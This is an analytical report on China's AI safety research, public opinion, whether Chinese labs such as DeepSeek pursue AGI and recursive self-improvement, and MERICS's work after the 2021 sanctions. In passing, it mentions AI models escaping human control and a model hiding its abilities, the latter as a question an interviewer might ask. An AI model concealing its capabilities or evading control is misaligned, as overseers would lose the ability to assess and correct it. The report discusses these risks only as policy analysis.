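### Who does the research and who pays for it

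Concordia identified the leading groups from the last two or three names on each paper, because the senior researchers who guided the work are usually listed last. In 2024, eleven groups qualified by having a researcher in one of those positions on at least three frontier safety papers. Most were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai, and the eleven groups together had written a substantial portion of the papers.

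Concordia counted 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 the following spring, a drop due mostly to a higher threshold for inclusion. The 2026 report has 28, more than double either earlier count, and 20 of them are at universities. If the threshold is still three papers, part of the rise may have come from each group publishing more, rather than from more groups working on safety.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in the 2026 report, a large share for one institution, though the field would continue without it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the laboratory as government-backed and says it exists primarily to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. The Chinese state therefore helps fund research on frontier risk, and it could redirect the money.

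Little is known about how much money there is for AI safety work in China. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the estimate has no category for AI safety. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign funders can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to go through the partner's bank account.

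Company spending is even harder to establish. An Ant Group executive said in December 2023 that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, but Zhou, Ng and Tse could not verify this. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They are in a position to know, because they run a Chinese safety community and teach courses that company employees attend, but they were also asking for donations, which gives them a reason to emphasise the shortage. The two figures may not conflict, because a company can count content moderation and privacy work as ethics.

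If a leading AI company has about five to ten people working on safety, a single large university group could have as many. The paper count would then be a poor guide to how much safety work happens at the companies that build the models.

### Polls of the public

Good polls on frontier risk are much rarer than papers on it. Zhou, Ng and Tse found only one new relevant poll of the Chinese public in the months before their 2024 report. The Paper, a state-backed news outlet in Shanghai, conducted the poll in early March 2024. In it, 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control.

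This figure is weak evidence. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, so they did not represent the population. It isn't clear what "loss of control" meant in the question. People could have been thinking of fraud or unemployment as easily as of a machine that nobody can switch off. Respondents also weren't asked how they weighed the dangers against the benefits. Zhou, Ng and Tse thought the Chinese public seemed to accept that AI could cause human extinction, but also to believe that the risk was controllable and the benefits were greater. They warned that this conclusion was tentative because none of the polls was representative.

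The poll is also more than two years old. It predates both the AI agent incidents that the CAC described in September 2026 and the argument over pacing, so it doesn't show what Chinese people think about either.

Censorship may also lead respondents to give the answers they consider safe, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Xi says that AI must remain under human control, so respondents risk little by agreeing that it might escape. It is riskier to say that the party would fail to stop it, or that Beijing should accept an American proposal to slow down. Polls are therefore probably least reliable on the questions that matter most to the dispute between hawks and cooperation advocates.

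Pollsters can partly get around this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements, show the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no respondent has said whether they agree with it.

No survey technique can remove the effect of censorship on the opinions themselves. People who have read only what the authorities allow about a danger may answer a pollster honestly and still repeat the official view.

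### What Chinese scientists say

The evidence about AI researchers consists mainly of what prominent scientists have said or signed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three people who were among the most vocal about safety, so it can't show what a typical engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek believes. But it does suggest a sensible way to interpret public statements: Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting the party, and some repeat a message they have been told to promote. Where the leadership hasn't settled on a position, scientists have considerable freedom, so their choice of subject is some indication of what they think.

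The essay also argues that the statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and not promoted abroad. A more plausible worry is that some scientists talk about extreme risks to join a global circle of far-sighted experts.

In 2023 Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed an international open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. In a 2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible, and said that the right response to risk was to strengthen defences rather than slow development. A survey could have recorded him as a supporter or an opponent of a pause, depending on the question. His academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

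Zhou Bowen argues that safety should advance at the same rate as ability, and his laboratory's output gives his statements more weight. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain, and he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons. A tally of scientists worried about "loss of control" would probably include him, though his worry then was different from that of most frontier safety researchers. (He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.)

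Statements by less famous people can be franker. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, which spread widely that September. Liu imagined a future in which AI either raised everyone's living standards or left a few companies in control of most resources. He broke off his description of the first outcome because he worried it wouldn't get past the censors.

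### Whether papers and opinions change anything

Hawks reply, with good reason, that papers and attitudes do not bind AI companies or the party. Liu's post supports their point. He expects AI to destroy the value of his own skills, but because other companies would carry on without him, he writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

An institution that writes safety tests may not report using them on its own models. In early 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a safety test with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm and cyberattacks. Around the same time it released its own model, InternLM2, whose technical report contained no safety test results, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse. The laboratory has since tested models for frontier risks in much more detail. Companies have been slow to change. Thorbecke writes that, by Concordia's count, only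 five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year.

The usual answer is that Chinese researchers have influenced rules before, as when scholars helped to soften the 2023 chatbot regulation. They also have access to leaders and state bodies. Gao Wen briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018. In late 2023 he wrote in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the party's publicity department that AGI could lead to human extinction. Concordia AI reports that on 31 March 2026 Zhou Bowen used the first meeting of his working group with state bodies to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 listed agent safety and AI guardrails among its priorities for the year, though it had probably drafted the list before he spoke.

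The 2023 precedent is weaker than it looks. Scholars and companies both wanted the CAC to drop a demand that nobody could meet, and dropping it also helped the industry. Mandatory tests for frontier risk would take companies time and money, and scholars would have to persuade the regulator against the companies' wishes. The rules protecting delivery workers are a better precedent because they imposed costs on powerful companies. But those rules followed a magazine article that millions of people could relate to, and the available polls are too poor to show whether the Chinese public feels anything similar about frontier risk.

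Hawks are therefore right that the paper count is weak evidence of what Beijing or the companies will do, though it is better evidence of what they could do. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. If the CAC decided to require such tests, it could find people in China who know how to write them. The parallel safety work that Carnegie's researchers recommend would also require each country to have its own experts.

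The number of safety papers matters much less for pacing. Researchers can publish more of them every month while companies build more powerful models just as fast, and the new models give researchers more to write about. More safety research could even work against pacing by strengthening the view that AI is powerful but governable. Chinese policymakers largely hold this view, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

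## Interviews, visits and leaks: does China's AI sector aim at AGI?

Anyone predicting whether China would slow down needs to know what Chinese companies and officials are trying to build. Accepting limits on the most powerful models would mean giving up a major goal if they want AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but they would give up less if they mainly want useful AI in factories and hospitals. Specialists disagree about which they want, and their dispute is a good test of how much talking to people in China adds to what analysts learn from documents.

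### The case for deployment

Until 2025, the common view was that China wanted to spread AI through its economy and had little interest in AGI. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese developers cared less than Americans about AGI timelines or self-improving AI, and more about practical uses. Zilan Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many people who follow the competition found this a relief, because it gave the United States time to extend its lead or safety research time to catch up.

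The main policy text behind this view is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It promotes AI in science, industry, consumer products and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, notes that the plan doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes and puts relatively little emphasis on frontier AI. The analyst Julian Gewirtz has asked whether the public focus on applications might be meant to hide an AGI effort. Sheehan can't rule that out, but he argues that China is short of money, chips, talent and officials' time for AI, so a plan that directs so much of them towards applications probably shows what the party wants most.

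Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, reads the same plan the opposite way. He thinks the party wants breakthroughs and deployment together, and says the plan makes "applied AGI" a national benchmark. But "applied AGI" is his own phrase, and the passages he quotes from the plan are about agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", none of which has to mean AGI. His evidence from local government is better. In 2023, for example, the city of Beijing called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" and for platforms to evaluate it.

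Even that evidence depends on how one translates 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. According to a CSET translator's note, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human thought. Johnson reads the term in the State Council's 2017 plan as an early reference to AGI, while Qian thinks readers at the time could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI.

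Qian argues that this milder reading no longer fits the national Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan includes goals to "explore pathways toward" 通用人工智能 and, separately, to develop general-purpose large models, so the two terms presumably refer to different things. This is the best documentary evidence that the central government has AGI in mind, but "explore" is a weak verb, and the plan's executive summary omits the goal.

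### The leaked DeepSeek meeting

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, answered questions from prospective investors for almost four hours. A purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. In it, Liang describes AGI as the company's main goal and products as a side effect of pursuing it.

The transcript is probably genuine, though some of its details may be wrong. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports that DeepSeek did not officially confirm it. An institution involved in the investment told the newspaper National Business Daily that the meeting had taken place and that the contents seemed credible, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). A note in the English version says that software transcribed the recording, speakers are not identified,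 and names and numbers may be inaccurate. DeepSeek's behaviour is indirect evidence that the transcript is genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of what he had said. A forgery could also have frustrated him, but he would then have had an obvious reason to deny it.

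Liang's wish to build AGI wasn't news. He had called it DeepSeek's ultimate goal in two earlier interviews with the Chinese publication 36Kr, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). The leak added his plan for getting there. A summary in ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives the steps in order:

1. Models that reason in writing before they answer.
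2. Agents that carry out tasks.
3. Continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge as it works.
4. A "singularity", at which models can develop their own successors.
5. Robots.

Liang puts DeepSeek at the second step and says nobody has a working method for the third. But he says DeepSeek has begun using its models to speed up its own research. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected questions and answers, he says the next model's first purpose is to help DeepSeek build the one after it. "We are now quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI," he says, although for now the AI works only alongside people. American companies describe recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, in much the same way.

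Liang's remarks should be read with caution because he was speaking to investors, and people raising money have a reason to sound ambitious. But some of what he told them was unflattering. According to ifeng's summary, he said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what the Americans had, and was 12 to 18 months behind them. Momentum Works reports that he put up 40 percent of the 50 billion yuan himself. His candor and his investment both make his commitment more believable than a slogan on a company website.

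ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. This silence is worrying but not conclusive, because investors chose most of the subjects and few of them would have come to discuss catastrophe. In a public document, DeepSeek would probably have included a paragraph about safety whether or not Liang cared about it.

### Five specialists and whose aims they describe

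Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. His evidence is largely public. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and other companies talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* draws on a transcript that a Chinese technology account published.

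Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries, and that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's political leaders care most about. He thinks Americans interpret each new result as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas Chinese leaders don't judge results that way. Sheehan and Chorzempa could easily both be right, because a company can pursue AGI even if its government mostly wants AI to improve industry.

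Kyle Chan made a related argument in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026. He accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but says that policymakers and the industry as a whole are running several races at once, in efficient models, adoption, and robots and other physical uses of AI. His claim is about where most of the effort goes, so one laboratory determined to build AGI would not refute it.

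Qian focuses mainly on what Chinese researchers think AGI requires. Many of them expect it to come through AI that has a body and learns by acting in the physical world. This would take longer than the software-driven leap that American companies expect. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and that everything depends on it. She says the push for AGI comes from below, from scientists and companies who present their research in the language of official plans.

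Part of the leak fits Qian's account poorly. Liang puts robots last, thinks coding agents matter most for now, and considers world models, which predict how the physical world will respond to an action, irrelevant to raising intelligence. Qian does say that China has no consensus on the route to AGI and that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots. But DeepSeek is the Chinese laboratory that Americans worry about most, and its plan looks a lot like those of American laboratories.

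CSET's analysts see more state direction. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than two years of government announcements about robots and other embodied AI, including a national grading guide whose highest level is AGI. It concludes that China is on a path to enrich itself and reach AGI at the same time. The announcements are good evidence that the state supports embodied AI, but most have obvious industrial purposes. Beijing's city government, for instance, wants 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan.

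### What founders want, what the state funds and what compute allows

Much of this dispute comes from treating a founder's ambitions, the state's spending and the supply of chips as evidence for one another. Liang's ambition is about as clear as a founder's can be. The state's intentions are harder to infer, even from its investment in his company. Fan and Li report that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for the sector, backed DeepSeek's first round. The fund may want AGI, but it could equally want cheap models for Chinese industry or a large customer for Chinese chips. (Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent", which is hard to square with the fund's investment unless he meant subsidies or a rescue.)

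Spending on robots is similarly hard to interpret. Hannas and colleagues see robots as a path to AGI. MERICS's *Embodied AI* treats the field as part of China's effort to transform its robotics industry, and stresses that it depends on Nvidia's chips and software. Qian thinks the government is probably worried about a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce. Money spent on a robot training centre could serve any of these aims, so analysts can't infer from the budget which one officials have in mind.

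Computing power limits how far any company can pursue its ambitions. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. DeepSeek gets some of its chips from within China. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leak, Huawei allocated it 16,000 of its newest chips, fewer than larger internet companies received, and Liang said DeepSeek could also "acquire some noncompliant chips", which a company is unlikely to say in a public interview.

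The chip shortage may also affect what researchers believe. Qian suggests that those with few chips have an incentive to favour theories in which robots and factory data matter more than chips. If so, some of China's apparent preference for slow, physical AGI could disappear once its laboratories had enough computing power, so neither hawks nor cooperation advocates should treat the preference as permanent.

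Laboratories can also work on self-improvement without mentioning AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says one of its systems discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. Qian thinks most technical readers would call both projects attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used the term. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement. He links to a social media post and gives no count, so this is the weakest of the three examples.

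### How analysts use interviews and visits

Analysts often plan visits around a conference, where they can meet many people in a few days, usually on condition that they name nobody. The most explicit recent example is the 2026 Shanghai report by Graylin and colleagues. Graylin ranked his contacts' requests by how often and how strongly they made them. Removing companies from American sanctions and export-control lists came first. The ranking is useful, but it shows what Chinese contacts wanted an American visitor to report back, which may differ from what they discuss among themselves.

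Some contacts told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. This may be true, but a company that wants chips would also have a reason to say it. Readers don't know who the contacts are, so they can't judge how much the contacts had to gain.

Other contacts may be sincere but badly informed. The heads of several laboratories told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering restrictions on exports of advanced models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories might not have heard yet, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the restriction might be narrower than it sounded.

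The leak allows a rare check on this kind of reporting. Graylin writes that DeepSeek is moving towards multimodality, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text, because it considers this a prerequisite for AGI. But according to the Chinese outlet Elsewhere, which gathered Liang's remarks to the investors from several sources, he said multimodality matters for products but is only a component, not part of the main line of work. Elsewhere warns that its wording may differ slightly from the original, and DeepSeek could have changed its mind between May and July. Still, a reader with only Graylin's account would probably have misunderstood DeepSeek's strategy.

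Visitors also meet an unusual selection of people. In *Topology of "China AI"*, afraw interviews an engineer called H, whom they met in Shenzhen on a tour with several American technology writers. H studied in California, reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe. This background makes him an excellent guide for a foreigner but unrepresentative of Chinese engineers.

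Visits can still reveal things that the documents leave out. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the major laboratories side with the economic planning agency, which wants the industry to grow, but need the CAC's permission to operate their models in China. Official texts already showed that the two agencies disagreed, but analysts needed conversations to learn which side the laboratories were on.

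### Keeping access, and running dialogues

Analysts who rely on interviews need visas, invitations and people who answer their messages, so they have a reason to leave out whatever would embarrass a host, even if nobody asks them to. The effect is hard to prove because readers never see the omitted material. But if Liang would suspend a funding round over a leak, an analyst who published such remarks could hardly expect another invitation from DeepSeek. The Chinese government can also cut off a whole institute, as it did when it sanctioned MERICS.

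Analysts who convene Track 2 dialogues, as Scott Singer does, have more access to Chinese experts but also need them to come to the next meeting. They may meet the same experts repeatedly, so they can notice when someone's views change and ask why. But a convener who concluded that the Chinese side had no real interest in AI safety would cast doubt on the value of the dialogue. That is a reason to look for support from someone without that role, though the convener's judgement may still be right.

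Such a person is hard to find because the specialists know one another. Qian thanks Singer for mentoring her project and Jason Zhou, apparently the Concordia researcher, for comments on drafts. Agreement among Qian, Carnegie and Concordia is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among strangers would be. Still, the specialists don't all think alike, since Qian describes AGI as a larger part of Chinese research than Tse did.

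The best argument for direct contact is that it can show whether the other side understands a risk. A committee can copy the phrase "loss of control" from a foreign report into a framework without understanding it. In a conversation, an American researcher can ask how a laboratory would notice that a model was hiding its abilities, and what it would do next. Someone who has thought about the problem will have an answer, or will know why it is difficult. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see the Americans as dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can build on that work. An interviewer could ask these laboratories what they would do if the American methods didn't work on their models, or if the Americans stopped publishing them.

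Follow-up questions can also reveal that two people mean different things by the same word. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as something conscious or godlike, and that they see it as one long-term goal among several. He thinks differing definitions may cause misunderstandings. But many Americans define AGI nearly the same way, so if a Chinese engineer tells a visitor that his company isn't trying to build a god, the company may still be trying to build AGI.

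Conversations are a less reliable guide to what a company or government will do. People who understand a danger can still misstate their plans, and an engineer who answers honestly may have no say in the decision.

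## MERICS and European research after the 2021 sanctions

China sanctioned MERICS, the largest European research group on the country, in March 2021. Most analysts who rely on visits to China still have that access but fear losing it. MERICS's work since the sanctions gives some idea of how much a group can learn about Chinese AI from outside.

### The sanctions of 22 March 2021

On 22 March 2021 the European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials and one security organisation over the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Britain, Canada and the United States took similar steps. Such sanctions freeze the targets' assets in the EU, bar individuals from travelling there and forbid EU entities to give the targets money (Parry, 2021, *Chinese counter-sanctions on EU targets*).

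Beijing retaliated the same day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed ten people and four organisations:

- five members of the European Parliament, including Reinhard Bütikofer, who chaired its delegation for relations with China
- three national legislators, from Belgium, Lithuania and the Netherlands
- two scholars, Adrian Zenz, who studies the internment camps in Xinjiang, and Björn Jerdén, who directed Sweden's national China centre
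- the EU Council's Political and Security Committee and the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee
- the Alliance of Democracies Foundation in Denmark, and MERICS

The ministry banned "the individuals concerned and their families" from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. It also restricted them and their associated companies and institutions from doing business with China. It didn't say what this meant for the staff of a listed institute. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) reported that the travel ban covered the scholars at MERICS, which then had more than 30 analysts. The wording may not matter much in practice. Steve Tsang, who directs the China Institute at SOAS in London, told Quartz that China could refuse them visas without any sanctions.

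### The case against MERICS, and its defenders

The ministry accused everyone on the list of harming China's interests and spreading "lies and disinformation", without giving examples. The Global Times had been making a more specific case against MERICS for years. In a January 2018 article translated by China Media Project (2018), its reporters claimed that around 80 percent of MERICS's articles up to March 2017 were negative. They said the share fell to around 50 percent after the newspaper ran a full-page report on the institute's "politicization". They also quoted an unnamed academic who called its work "China research for the entertainment section", and suggested that the institute's president was leaving because the funder had doubts.

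The reporters didn't explain how they classified articles as negative, so nobody can check the percentages. Their account of the funder is also doubtful, since they mention that the foundation was preparing a second round of funding for MERICS.

After the sanctions, the Global Times said MERICS was a target partly because of its size, and that without ties to China "its research channel will hardly be sustainable". The maritime analyst Mark Valencia quotes this passage in *China's sanctions on Western think tanks*, published in Pearls and Irritations. The Global Times often reflects official thinking, and if it does here, one purpose of the sanctions was to damage the institute's research.

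MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and said it would go on publishing fact-based analysis and looking for opportunities for dialogue.

Observers had expected Beijing to punish politicians and Zenz, but not a mainstream institute. Quartz compared MERICS to the Aspen Institute, and The China Project's *Editor's note for Friday, March 26, 2021* (2021) noted that it lacked Zenz's reputation for research on the Uyghurs. Tsang guessed that MERICS was sanctioned for its reports on sensitive subjects. *China hits back at EU sanctions over Xinjiang affairs* (Chen, Zhao and Hu, 2021) cited a Chinese expert who said that some targets had no direct say on Xinjiang but had repeatedly challenged China on human rights, and that the list was a warning to the EU about interference in general. An institute that European officials listen to is a better target for such a warning than an obscure one.

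MERICS had also given Beijing some reason to be annoyed in 2018, when it and another Berlin think tank, the Global Public Policy Institute, urged European leaders to act "swiftly and decisively" against Chinese efforts to gain influence.

Thorsten Benner, who directs that second think tank, called the targeting of a whole research institute "something entirely new". He and more than 30 other directors signed the *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (Aaltola, Ahlström and colleagues, 2021), which promised to stand by the targeted researchers. Nearly 1,000 academics had signed a separate statement by 1 April, according to *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing* (Liu, 2021). In *We Stand with MERICS*, four scholars at CSIS, a Washington think tank, praised MERICS's "independent, evidence-based research". Beijing then blocked the CSIS website in China, Magnier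 reported in *China blocks US think tank Centre for Strategic and International Studies website*. CSIS regularly works with MERICS, so it knows the institute's research but also has an interest in defending it.

### Is MERICS still under sanctions?

Beijing may have considered lifting the sanctions within months of imposing them. *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* (Lo) cites unnamed sources who said that a former Chinese ambassador met MERICS representatives in November 2021 and that the Chinese side seemed to want to step back from the sanctions. The EU then renewed its own sanctions, and the attempt failed.

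In April 2025 China lifted its sanctions on the four targeted politicians who still sat in the European Parliament and on the parliament's human rights subcommittee. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported on 1 May that MERICS was still under sanctions. China lifted its sanctions on Bütikofer, who had left the parliament, in July. Its foreign ministry then said that the two sides had decided to "simultaneously and comprehensively lift the restrictions on mutual exchanges", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM confirms restriction removal on former EU lawmaker Reinhard Buetikofer* (2025).

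The ministry used "comprehensively" about exchanges between legislatures, so the word doesn't show that the sanctions on MERICS were lifted too. That month, Fakti carried a news agency report that sanctions on several organisations in the EU remained. OpenSanctions, an unofficial database, also lists MERICS as a target in an undated entry, *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)*. The sanctions on MERICS therefore probably still stand in December 2026, although the dated reports are more than a year old.

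### What MERICS lost

After the sanctions, MERICS researchers could no longer do ordinary fieldwork by travelling to China, attending conferences there or interviewing people in person. Una Bērziņa-Čerenkova, a Latvian scholar who was about to begin a fellowship at MERICS, told Quartz that she had been visiting China for 17 years and might not be able to return. The sanctions also had effects inside Europe, where one conference, according to Benner, had already withdrawn its invitation to a sanctioned researcher.

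Valencia argued that scholars who are cut off from primary sources on China lose credibility. He is affiliated with a research institute in China and thought critics of Beijing should have expected retaliation, but his point about sources is reasonable. He also noticed that Chinese scholars were becoming more reluctant to deal with Western colleagues who criticise China in public. That reluctance would make it harder for MERICS to replace visits to China with video calls or meetings in Europe.

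The effect of the sanctions is hard to isolate because researchers who were not sanctioned were also losing access. Pandemic rules kept most foreign visitors out of China until early 2023. The CSIS scholars wrote in 2021 that China was issuing fewer visas for sensitive research and that fieldwork had become risky even on economic subjects. They knew of foreign experts who had been followed or harassed, and of Chinese contacts who had been interrogated by the authorities. China had also detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian think tank analyst, for more than two years.

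Even a group that can still talk to Chinese experts has to consider which ones it reaches. MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024) divides Chinese think tanks into official, semi-official and "civil". Official think tanks have the most direct influence on policy but work under the tightest control. Civil think tanks have the least direct influence, and limited access to data may hold back their research. A foreigner who can meet only the freer experts will therefore hear franker opinions, but from people who know less about the government's plans.

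A group that can't visit China relies more on public documents and databases, but some of these have also become harder for foreigners to use. In the spring of 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign access to some collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. That May, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that American think tanks had partly prompted the wider restrictions on data by using open Chinese sources to write about sensitive subjects.

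If that report is right, the China research groups helped cause a loss of access that affects them all. CSET's work on Chinese military contracts, which Remler used, is the kind of research that could alarm officials. Each group gains from publishing a striking discovery, but when officials respond by closing the source, every group loses it, including those whose work supports cooperation.

European readers have few substitutes for MERICS. *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (MERICS, 2026) counts 12 China experts at think tanks in Prague, enough to put Czechia behind only Germany and Sweden among the eleven countries compared.

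### Counting joint research in 2023

*AI entanglements* (2023), MERICS's largest study of AI since the sanctions, depended very little on access to China. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific literature, for English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China and one in Europe. They found 36,951, almost half with British partners. They used the business database Crunchbase for data on investments.

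| Share of AI papers with both European and Chinese authors | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| In Europe's total | about 5% | about 10% |
| In China's English-language total | about 6% | about 8% |
| In Britain's total (Chinese partners) | 11% | 21% |

The shares suggest that Europe was coming to depend on Chinese co-authors faster than China was on European ones. They would be even more unequal if MERICS had counted papers in Chinese, because roughly 80 percent of Chinese-authored AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals.

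MERICS counted 16,386 papers with a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties to. It calls this roughly half of the total, though it is 44 percent. The number is easy to misuse because it is based on where the authors work, not what the papers are about, and MERICS found many medical and environmental papers by authors at such universities. To identify the worrying papers, it searched for keywords on surveillance, cybersecurity and military uses, then checked whether the Chinese partner was a risky one for that subject. It found a 2022 paper by a researcher at the German military's university in Munich and colleagues at a Chinese military university. They used machine learning to extract data from remote sensing images, which automated targeting systems need to do.

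The loss of access might show in the interviews. The interviewees described in the endnotes include a European computer scientist, the leadership of a northern European university, an export controls officer and employees of European companies with AI research in China. The endnotes don't describe anyone as working at a Chinese institution. This may have nothing to do with the sanctions, since the study was meant to inform European policy. Still, it means MERICS could report how Europeans saw the partnerships but not what the Chinese researchers wanted from them.

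MERICS proposed better advice for researchers, narrowly targeted screening of staff, and possibly new export controls on certain software. It did not recommend cutting ties, which it said would have "grave costs" for Europe and sacrifice opportunities to work with China on developing AI safely.

### Self-reliance and later work

The following year, MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* described three Chinese responses to American chip controls: a national computing network, state laboratories that pool resources to train large models, and a search for partners outside the United States.

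Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which Gao Wen directs, plays a leading role in the first two. With Huawei, it is building a grid that connects computing centres and combines different kinds of chips. A developer short of the best Nvidia chips could then run a job on whatever hardware the grid had free. Gao compared this to buying electricity without caring where the power station is. By March 2023, more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning computing centres for AI.

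MERICS doubted that the plan would work smoothly, because rival agencies could waste money on overlapping projects and companies might not want to help their competitors. Its evidence came mainly from policy documents, the laboratory's website, speeches and earlier studies. These are good sources for what officials want the network to do, but MERICS could only say that it "remains to be seen" whether companies would share their computing power. Researchers visiting Shenzhen could at least ask about this.

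More recent publications have been shorter. In March 2026 Wendy Chang, who covers AI at MERICS, published a comment on Beijing's decision to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. Its title in MERICS's *Trade and Investment* listing says that Beijing "balances self-reliance goals with AI growth". The comment qualifies the 2024 study, because a government that wanted self-reliance above all would have refused the chips.

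In MERICS's *Outbound investment protections + Expanded export controls + Xi in Pyongyang* (2026), lead analyst Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau drew on papers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including one on how to choose technologies for export restrictions. He concluded that policy circles in Beijing see global innovation networks as "instruments of national power", and advised Europeans who still see technology cooperation as mainly commercial to read the same papers. Relying on such papers is a sensible way to work without access because they were written for Chinese readers, though the government may not adopt the papers' ideas.

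### Has MERICS become more critical?

MERICS sounds warier about technology cooperation in 2026 than it did in 2023. But this compares a long report that weighs benefits and drawbacks with a few sentences in a news briefing, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

The sanctions don't explain the warning very well. MERICS was already criticising China before 2021, in two 2018 reports, one on political influence and one on China's pursuit of technologies with military uses. If resentment had driven its research, the effect should have been strongest soon after the sanctions, but the 2023 study argued for keeping most research ties. New staff don't explain the warning either, since Groenewegen-Lau was already writing for MERICS about Chinese innovation policy in February 2023.

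Later events explain more of the wariness about technology cooperation than the sanctions do. By 2026 China had imposed export controls on rare earths, and the briefing cites a news report that a Chinese team had drafted a list of technologies to restrict in 63 sectors. An analyst with no grievance over the sanctions could become warier after reading that.

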